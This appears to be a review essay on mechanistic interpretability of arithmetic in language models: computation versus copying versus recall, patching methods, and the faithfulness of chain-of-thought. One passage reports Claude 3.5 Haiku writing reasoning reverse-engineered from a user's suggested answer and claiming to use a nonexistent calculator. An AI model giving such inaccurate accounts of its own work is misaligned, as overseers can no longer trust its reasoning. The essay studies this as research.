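If this is right, disabling the same 50 heads should ruin a sum when the operands are far apart in a long text, even though the MLPs can still add. Nobody seems to have run this test with numbers, but the heads matter when a model has to combine distant pieces of information. With them disabled, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on stories in which it had to track where an object was.

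## Can arithmetic itself be a kind of recall?

When Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues deleted rarely used weight directions, arithmetic got worse along with factual recall. One possible reason is that models store some arithmetic answers as facts, much as many people remember that 7 times 8 is 56. To check that models weren't just repeating answers, *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025) removed from its training data every calculation that also appeared in the test problems. It made an exception for single-digit numbers because the researchers expected the model to memorize those anyway.

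A model is less likely to have memorized a sum like 347 + 231, because there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and it can only memorize sums it has seen. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched about 2.6 million public records from the later stages of a model family's training for the sums in its own test. The search found 76 of 98 two-digit sums, one of 98 four-digit sums (9999 + 1) and no six-digit sums. It didn't cover pretraining, the first and much larger stage, so the missing sums may still have occurred there.

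We therefore need tests that could tell a calculation from a lookup.

### Four tests

| Test | 7 × 8 | 347 + 231 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model succeed on operands it never saw together? | We would have to train a model without this product | We can search open training data for the sum |
| Do many problems depend on the same components? | Damage that ruins 7 × 8 should also affect 7 × 9 and 6 × 8 | Damage to the units digit should affect sums of all sizes |
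| Does the answer follow a changed operand? | Changing the 7 to a 6 inside the model should give 48 | Changing only the last digit of 231 to 2 should give 579 |
| Are the errors close to the right value? | 55 or 57 | 568 or 579 |

**Unseen operands.** Small models trained from scratch can solve arithmetic problems that were not in their training data. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a model trained on about a quarter of the 3,481 possible pairs of operands could also add the rest. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) trained a model with about 700,000 weights to add and multiply binary numbers, and it was almost as accurate on new operands as on those in training. So transformers can learn a general method. But a model that has learned one may still recall 7 × 8 from memory, as most people do. To test whether it can compute that product, we would have to keep 7 × 8, 8 × 7 and 56 ÷ 8 out of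 its training data, which is hardly possible with a model trained on ordinary text.

Components shared between sums are evidence of calculation only if they respond to the numbers in a regular way, because recalled facts share components too. For example, the same attention heads can extract the capitals of Poland and China. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found 28 shared neurons that do respond regularly in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Each responds at regular intervals as the sum increases, such as at every second or every tenth number. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. If each neuron stored the answer to one sum, losing 28 would affect only 28 of the 10,000 possible sums.

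**A changed operand.** Changing part of a number is more informative than replacing a whole 7 with a 6, because a model with a stored table would also have an entry for 6 × 8. When Baeumel and colleagues exchanged only the neurons for the units digit in Llama3-8B, only that digit of the answer changed in about half of the additions. A table of complete sums has no entry for such a mixture.

A wrong answer close to 56 doesn't show whether a model calculated or recalled 7 × 8, because a model that looked up a neighbouring entry in the times table would answer 48, 54 or 63. Answers such as 55 or 57 are better evidence of an imprecise calculation, since they aren't products of two single-digit numbers. Feucht and colleagues produced errors of this kind by switching off two neurons that distinguish even from odd sums, which moved probability from the right answer to its immediate neighbours.

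These tests give good evidence that language models calculate 347 + 231, but much weaker evidence that they calculate 7 × 8. Most of the interventions concern addition, and memory would be most useful for the multiplication tables.

### Are common numbers easier?

The best-known evidence for memory comes from Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They asked GPT-J and two smaller models questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" and counted how often the numbers occur in the Pile, the public 800-gigabyte text collection that all three models were trained on. They defined the performance gap as a model's accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers minus its accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

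The table shows GPT-J's results with two solved examples in the prompt. The last column instead uses how often the first operand occurs within a few words of the right answer.

| Task | Accuracy | Gap by frequency of the first operand | Gap by frequency of operand and answer together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.9 points |
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 89.9 points |

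For multiplication, a gap of 77.6 points means that GPT-J got at most 22.4% right on the rarest tenth of numbers. Even these numbers occur millions of times in the Pile. The size of the numbers alone doesn't explain the gap, since GPT-J's accuracy with 24 differed from its accuracy with 23 by more than 20 points.

Razeghi and colleagues say that a model that had learned to reason should do about equally well on common and rare numbers, but that they are not making a causal claim. There are at least two other explanations for better results on common numbers. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes calculations like 10 × 37 easy. A model may also encode a number more accurately the more often it has processed it, which would help it calculate as well as remember. The larger gap in the last column seems to be more direct evidence of stored products, but an operand and its product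 probably occur together most often when the other operand is small, as in 24 × 2 = 48, which also makes the calculation easier.

The *Pythia* models, whose training data is also public, allowed a later test at different sizes and stages of training. *Pythia* (2023) reports the following gaps for multiplication with four solved examples:

| Model size | After 13,000 training steps | After 143,000 training steps |
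|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | 2.8 points | 8.6 points |
| 1 billion | 7.8 points | 12.8 points |
| 2.8 billion | 12.6 points | 66.0 points |
| 12 billion | 13.2 points | 75.6 points |

A model that fails at nearly every multiplication can't show a large gap, so the small gaps in small models don't mean that they generalize better. The growth of the gap in larger models suggests that they became good at multiplying common numbers before rare ones. This could happen if they stored more products, or if a general method became reliable for some numbers first.

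These models are old, and current ones may not show gaps this large. A better test would compare problems that appear in the training data as complete equations with problems that don't, keeping the operands similar in size. Searches like the one that found 76 of 98 two-digit sums could supply both groups.

### Memorized answers that build on a calculation

A model that has memorized a sum may still use its method for adding. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied this by training small transformers on problems with some wrong answers. Their addition task had 40,000 training sums of two numbers between 1000 and 4999. In the main experiments, 5% of these sums had answers with every digit wrong. For instance, the training data might give 7143 as the answer to 3012 + 2473 (correctly 5485). The model could learn such an answer only by memorizing it.

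A four-layer model ended up nearly perfect both at repeating the wrong answers to mislabeled sums and at solving new sums. It learned to add before it learned the wrong answers. By step 4,000 of 12,000, it gave the right answers to almost all the mislabeled sums, though it had never seen those answers. It started giving the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

Du and colleagues then used early decoding on the fully trained model to see which first digit it would predict after each layer. On the mislabeled sums, after the second-to-last layer, the model predicted the right digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10%. After the last layer, it predicted the right digit close to 0% of the time and the memorized one close to 100%. The model was still calculating the right answer and then replacing it with the memorized one. A larger model with the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B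 showed the same two stages.

The right answer could have remained in the model without being used, so Du and colleagues also intervened. They used a second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer correctly, the model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew's crush is Helen. It can repeat a memorized wrong answer without identifying Drew. The researchers removed the directions in the residual stream from which a probe could identify the person in the middle, until the probe's accuracy fell below 10%. Removing them substantially reduced the probability of the memorized answers, especially when done in layer 2, though it harmed correct reasoning more.

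For addition, they patched between two versions of the same model. One was the final version, and the other was from step 1,000, when it could add but hadn't yet memorized the wrong answers. They ran both on the same sum and copied the earlier version's MLP activations into the final one, a layer at a time. They measured the effect as

faithfulness = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_corrupt) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_corrupt)

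Here ℓ is the average logit of the first digit of the answer in question. The clean run is the final model without intervention, and the corrupt run replaces all its MLP activations with those from a different sum. A faithfulness of 1 means the patch did not lower ℓ, and 0 means it lowered ℓ as much as replacing all the MLP activations did. In the higher layers, the patch reduced faithfulness sharply for memorized answers but only slightly for new sums.

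The change is visible in single neurons. The model had memorized the wrong answer 6108 for 3536 + 4028, which equals 7564. The neuron with the most influence on this answer normally responds to results between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Its overall pattern stayed much the same during training, but its activation on this one sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18. Du and colleagues call such exceptions "outlier heuristics".

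A large patching effect in the late MLPs at the last token doesn't prove that the model calculated the answer, because a memorized answer can depend on the same MLPs. Du and colleagues also report that the components for adding largely overlap with those for memorized sums. This overlap is weaker evidence, because the memorized sums involved a very large share of the model's connections and would overlap with almost anything.

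Unlike these examples, the products in a multiplication table are correct. Once a model can calculate 7 × 8, further training on 7 × 8 = 56 has little error left to correct, so the model may never store the answer separately. But a model could also store 56 early and learn to multiply later. Du and colleagues point out that some small networks memorize their training data long before they generalize.

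### How many days are in three weeks?

Some questions need both a stored number and a calculation. To work out how many days are in three weeks, a model can recall the 7 and multiply it by the 3 in the prompt. We would then expect early MLPs at "weeks" to matter, as in factual recall, and late MLPs at the last token, as in arithmetic. Attention would have to bring both numbers together. But "three weeks" and "21 days" occur together often enough that the model might remember the whole answer, so asking about seventeen weeks would be a safer test.

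The fixed-result control also works for such questions. Three spiders have 24 legs in total, and so do four ants. Suppose we ask about the spiders and overwrite a component with its value from the question about the ants. If the component carries only the number of legs per animal, the answer should become 18 (three times six). If it carries only the number of animals, the answer should become 32 (four times eight). If it carries the result, the answer should stay 24.

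Razeghi and colleagues tested GPT-J on converting weeks into days. Given eight solved examples, it got 28.6% right, with a 70.6-point gap in accuracy between common and rare combinations of number and unit. On converting decades into years, it got 99.6% right with no gap, probably because it only had to add a zero. These results don't show whether the model failed to recall the 7 or failed to multiply by it, and it could also have inferred the 7 from the solved examples instead of recalling it.

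The best evidence on how a model combines the two steps comes from Feucht and colleagues. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model has to know that August is the eighth month, which the prompt doesn't mention. It then seems to calculate 6 + 8 = 14 and convert 14 into February, rather than move six places around a circle of twelve months, even though its activations at the month's name arrange the months in a circle.

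Feucht and colleagues identified the part of the residual stream at the last token that carries the answer, and patched it from a question about months into an ordinary sum such as "a + b =". In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the predicted number, such as 14, or that number plus 100. It never named a month. Patches from questions whose answer was March produced 3 or 15, depending on the sum behind the question. Patching in the opposite direction, from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions.

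There are only 144 combinations of a month and a number from 1 to 12, so the model could have memorized them all. It answered 82% of them correctly. However, a stored link from "six months after August" to "February" wouldn't produce the sum 14 (8 + 6), which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the model got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, 63% of patches into a sum still gave the right total, which is 30 (10 + 20) in this example. In those cases the model had added correctly but converted the total into the wrong month.

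The order of the layers fits this account. The offset, such as "six", reaches the last token around layer 15, and the MLP in layer 18 combines it with the month. Patching experiments in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) suggest that a similar model, Llama 3 8B, produces the name of the month in its MLPs around layers 20 to 25. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the model converts 14 into February, and they tested only one model. Much larger models can also add to a recalled number without writing out any steps. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V3 correctly answered 54% of questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?"

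### Small lookups or a distributed calculation?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* describes a "bag of heuristics" that can be seen as either recall or calculation. Each rule could be seen as an entry in a small table, so that the model recalls many small facts and combines them. We do something similar when we add 347 + 231 on paper and use the remembered fact that 7 + 1 is 8 to get the last digit. But combining the facts can also be seen as calculation, since no single neuron holds the answer, 578, and the same neurons can produce answers that were not in the model's training data.

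The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B show how close the two views are. Each neuron multiplies two values. For questions about months, weekdays or hours, one value depends on the first input and the other on the second in about 17 of them. In one neuron, the first value is high for hours that are multiples of five, such as 15:00, and the second is high for offsets such as 1, 6 and 11. This neuron looks like the entry for 0 + 1 in an addition table of remainders after division by 5.

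But a full table of these remainders would need 25 entries, and one for last digits would need 100. The 28 neurons also cover several other periods, so they can't hold a separate entry for every combination. Feucht and colleagues found that neurons with the same period work together. Each adds an arrow of a certain length, and the arrows together point to the right position on the dial. When the researchers switched off all the MLP neurons in that layer except these 28, the model still got 86% of sums right. A distributed calculation describes this model better than a lookup table does.

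To separate the two views more clearly, we could train a model without any sums in which one operand ends in 7 and the other in 8, then test it on 27 + 18. A model that relies on a table of last digits would lack the entry it needs, while one that rotates a dial could still get the final 5. *Assign and Add* left out random pairs, which doesn't test this because the training data still includes every combination of last digits.

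A different approach is to compare memorized and calculated sums within one model. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) trained models on addition, with 1% of the examples drawn from ten fixed pairs of numbers and 99% from addition in general. The researchers stopped training once the models showed both kinds of answer, so they could compare the neurons involved.

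Marques and colleagues offer a test for models that already know the addition tables. Their toolkit trains a model on a false answer to each of the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, then retrains it on the correct answers to 57 of them. If the model also returns to the correct answers for the other 24, it hasn't simply relearned its answers one by one. The toolkit also teaches rules such as "the sum plus 18" and compares each with a control in which the added number is random, so a model can get the control right only through memory or luck. Their manual reports no results. Success with "the sum plus 18" also wouldn't settle whether arithmetic can be a kind of recall, because a model could look up 5 + 3 = 8 and then calculate 8 + 18.

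## Can these comparisons show how a model reached one particular answer?

In GPT-J, the late last-token MLPs account for 40.2% of the patching effect in arithmetic and 8.7% in copying. If we patch a single prompt and get a share of 45%, computation is a better guess than copying. But the guess could easily be wrong if some copied answers also reach 45%, and we can't tell whether they do, because Stolfo and colleagues published only averages over many pairs of prompts.

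An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose three quarters of computed answers have a share of 50% and the rest have 10%, which gives an average of 40%. Suppose 85% of copied answers have a share of 2% and the rest have 48%, which gives an average of about 9%. If we label every answer with a share above 25% as computed, we catch 75% of the computed answers (the true positive rate) but also mislabel 15% of the copied ones (the false positive rate). Now imagine 1,000 answers, of which the model computed 100 and copied 900:

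| | Computed | Copied |
|---|---|---|
| Share above 25% | 75 | 135 |
| Share below 25% | 25 | 765 |

We would label 210 answers as computed and be right about only 75 of them, or 36%. If the model had computed half of the 1,000 answers, the same rule would be right 83% of the time. In general,

odds after the test = odds before the test × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

Here the test multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.15 = 5, from 1:9 to 5:9. A second test with the same rates would raise them to 25:9, a probability of 74%, if the two tests' errors are independent.

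The averages for GPT-J would also be the same if every computed answer had a share of 40% and every copied one had 9%. In that case, the 25% rule would never fail. To tell which case is closer to the truth, we would need the share for each prompt, and for recalled answers as well.

Showing how a model reached even one answer takes more than one measurement. When we study 25 + 7, we have to patch from another sum, and the effect depends on which sum we choose. It would be better to patch from many other sums and look at the range of effects.

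### Testing a single answer

Since one test can mislead, we can combine several. Take this prompt: "The plan for one week has 3 rest days and 4 running days. Each run is 7 km long. How many days does the plan cover?" The model could get the answer, 7, by adding 3 and 4, by wrongly copying the distance, or by recalling the length of a week. We could proceed as follows:

1. **Change an operand.** If there are 5 running days, a model that adds should answer 8.
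2. **Change the number it may have copied.** If each run is 9 km long, a model that copies the distance should answer 9.
3. **Change the subject of the fact.** If the plan is for one weekend, a model that relies on recall should answer 2.
4. **Patch the late last-token MLPs.** Run the original prompt, but give these MLPs the values they had on whichever changed prompt produced a different answer.
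5. **Disable the retrieval heads.** Use heads that matter for copying in this particular model, and disable equally many random heads as a control.
6. **Patch the subject.** Replace the early MLP outputs at "week" with those from "weekend".
7. **Compare with known cases.** Run the same tests on similar prompts for which we know the route.

| Test | Adding | Copying | Recalling |
|---|---|---|---|
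| 4 running days become 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 km becomes 9 km | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| "week" becomes "weekend" | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Patching the late last-token MLPs | Large effect | Small effect | Small effect |
| Disabling retrieval heads | Small effect | The model loses the answer | Small effect |
| Patching early MLPs at "week" | Small effect | Small effect | Large effect |

Changing the candidate number is safer than removing it. When Liu removed the last number from written reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B finished many of the calculations it had skipped while it had a number to copy. Similarly, a model that originally copied the 7 might add 3 and 4 once the 7 is gone, and still answer 7. Any change to the prompt could make the model switch methods, so the procedure also includes interventions on the original prompt.

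The test with retrieval heads needs the most care. Models differ in how many of these heads they use, so if an answer doesn't change, we may have disabled too few. Liu measured how often a model read the right answer off its reasoning. In Llama-3.2-1B, disabling five heads lowered that rate from 99% to 79%. None of the 21 wrong answers was a plain copy, and 14 were two or three times the right number, which Liu interprets as failed attempts to recalculate. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, disabling five heads had no effect, and accuracy collapsed only when about 17 were disabled.

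Disabling random heads can also change some answers. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Qwen3-8B's retrieval score was 0.401 normally, 0.321 without the five highest-scoring heads, and between 0.358 and 0.402 without various numbers of random heads. Those differences are clear over 800 questions, but a single lost answer could be due to chance. We would also have to disable several random sets of heads and check that the model still gives the same answer each time.

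We need test cases where we already know whether the model computed, copied or recalled the answer. A story with one random number and nothing to add can supply copied answers, and long sums that don't occur in the training data can supply computed ones. For recalled sums, we could teach the model a few arbitrary wrong answers, as Du and colleagues did. We could then count how often each pattern of results occurs for each kind of answer, which would give us the true and false positive rates that the published averages don't provide.

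Some patterns would remain ambiguous. If the answer changes to match the operands and the late MLPs have a large effect, the model may have calculated 3 + 4 or recalled the sum, since memorized sums can depend on the same MLPs. If the late MLPs and the retrieval heads both matter, the model may have computed the answer from operands that the heads retrieved from far back in a long text. If disabling random heads also makes the answer wrong, the intervention has probably just damaged the model.

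It's also possible that no single change affects the answer, because two routes both lead to 7. Lindsey and colleagues found something like this when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One route inside the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another went directly from Dallas to Austin. We could change both the distance and the word "week" to see whether adding alone still gives 7. But if either route is enough on its own, there may be no single route to identify.

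### A calculation that worked backwards

Lindsey and colleagues examined single answers more directly, using attribution graphs as they did for 36 + 59. An attribution graph shows which features are active on one prompt, with estimates of how much each contributes to the others and to the next token. It doesn't depend on an average over other prompts.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It can't calculate this cosine, at least not directly. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its written reasoning, Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5.

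The graph showed that the 0.8 came from the hint. Features for the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 fed into a feature for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8", which made the digit 8 more likely. The model had divided the suggested answer by 5 and written the result in place of the cosine.

The researchers checked this by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing the features for the division or for the digit 8 made an 8 less likely, and suppressing those for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. They also changed the hint, and Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the newly suggested answer. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model calculating the root of 64, and the model reached the right answer whatever the hint was.

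In a third example, Claude again had to compute the cosine, but without the hint. It wrote that it used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues think it guessed, but they can't rule out a calculation their method missed.

In the hint example, distinguishing between computing, copying and recalling isn't enough to show that the model carried out a different calculation from the one it wrote down. Changing the prompt would suggest that the model copied the final 4, because that number follows the hint. Patching might correctly suggest that it computed the 0.8, which isn't in the prompt. To detect the different calculation, we also need to know which numbers went into it, as the graph showed.

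Lindsey and colleagues already had a clear guess about what they would find, and they describe the example as somewhat artificial. An investigator with no suspicion about a particular answer would have a harder task. The paper's graphs also don't explain why the model's attention picked up the hint.

### When the answer is already in the reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, it can produce each number in a different way. Suppose it writes "5 × 6 = 30. 30 + 12 = 42. The answer is 42." It may have computed the first 42 and copied the second. Patching just before the second 42 would then correctly show that the model copied it, but testing whether the model did the addition requires patching before the first.

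Liu's experiments show that the last step can depend very little on the earlier ones. Liu took problems the models had solved and replaced every number in the reasoning except the correct answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered 100% of the problems correctly, and Llama-3.2-1B answered 99%. When Liu replaced the correct answer too, accuracy fell to 8% and 12%, respectively.

But these models don't copy whatever number comes last. Liu put a wrong number after otherwise correct reasoning and varied the words around it:

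| Words around the wrong number X | Qwen2.5-1.5B copies X | Llama-3.2-1B copies X |
|---|---|---|
| "the answer is X" | 89% | 88% |
| "should be X" | 77% | 85% |
| X alone | 45% | 26% |
| "Note: X" | 21% | 34% |

Larger models seem less likely to follow a wrong answer, though studies disagree about the size at which this begins. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct reasoning that ended with a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion weights followed the wrong answer in 63 to 100% of cases. Phi-4, which has 14 billion, did so in 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B in about 1%. Qwen2.5-7B was almost never right in Garcia's test, but Liu found that it copied a wrong number less than 10% of the time. Garcia and Liu worded and placed the wrong answers differently, which may explain the different results.

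The 32-billion-parameter model's resistance to a wrong answer doesn't prove that it recalculated the result from the written steps, because it might be able to solve the problem from the question alone. Garcia therefore recommends also asking the question without any reasoning. If the model does about as well, its resistance is weak evidence of how it uses the steps.

Garcia also tested how much the last steps matter. Altering the last third of the reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points when the reasoning ended with a statement of the answer. After Garcia deleted that statement, the same alteration lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The last steps had seemed essential mainly because they contained the answer.

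Altering a calculated result is a better test of calculation than altering a number quoted from earlier in the text, because a model may correct a misquoted number just by copying the original again. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes errors by how much evidence for the right number remains. If the reasoning misquotes a number, the original is still in the text. If it contains a wrong result, such as 5 × 6 = 32, the model has to redo the calculation to recover. If the 32 also appears in later steps, they add evidence for the wrong value. The paper therefore predicts that models will recover most often from misquoted numbers and least often from repeated errors.

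A model could also work out the answer before it starts to write. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) argues against this for multi-step arithmetic problems, based on probes and interventions suggesting that the model settles on its final answer only after the written reasoning begins. Shalev Merin tested the same idea with problems in which one variable depends on another. Before the reasoning began, a probe could detect both the sum and the difference of the operands (as remainders after division by 5), so the model had combined the operands but hadn't clearly carried out the required operation. Interfering with the directions that encoded the intermediate value barely changed what the model wrote. This is consistent with the model calculating as it writes, but another of Shalev Merin's tests was inconclusive.

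### Replayed reasoning and hidden carries

A model may copy a wrong result even when it can do the calculation, so its ability to add two numbers doesn't show that it added them to reach a particular answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tests two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from an early stage of its later training and the final one. Without written reasoning, the early version solved 99 of 100 additions and the final version 98. For ten of these sums, both versions were right without reasoning, but the early version's own written reasoning had led to a wrong answer. When both versions were given that reasoning up to just before the final answer, the early version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final version seven times.

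Incomplete reasoning also lowered accuracy. Both versions could solve nearly all the sums with no reasoning, but when the study cut the reasoning off after two thirds and asked for the answer, they were right only 17 to 22% of the time. They may have given partial results as the answer.

The study then looked for the calculation inside the model, using carries. At the end of the prompt, a probe could tell whether a column would receive a carry with 71 to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. Three interventions tried to add or remove a carry in problems where this should change exactly one digit of the answer:

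| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Moving an activation along the probe's direction | No more effect than random directions |
| Swapping a learned part of an activation, about half of its dimensions | The predicted answer in 1.6% of cases (early version) and 12.5% (final version) |
| Patching the eight tokens before the column's calculation | Never the predicted answer in 64 pairs of problems |

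These null results are weak evidence that the model doesn't calculate with carries. The information may be spread over more tokens and layers than the interventions covered, or the model may reach the right digit without a separate carry, for instance by estimating the size of the whole sum. Likewise, if patching has no effect on one particular answer, the model may still have calculated it in a place or form that we didn't test.

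Intervening on the written carries had a clearer effect. While the model continued a piece of reasoning, the study blocked its attention to the sentence that applied a carry. This changed the digit that depended on the carry hardly more often than blocking a random sentence did. Blocking both that sentence and the one that produced the carry lowered the final version's accuracy from 93% to 54%, while blocking a random pair lowered it to 79%. Apparently the model could get the carry from either sentence, so blocking only one would have made the written carry look unimportant. But blocking both also changed other digits, so the lost carry can't explain the whole drop.
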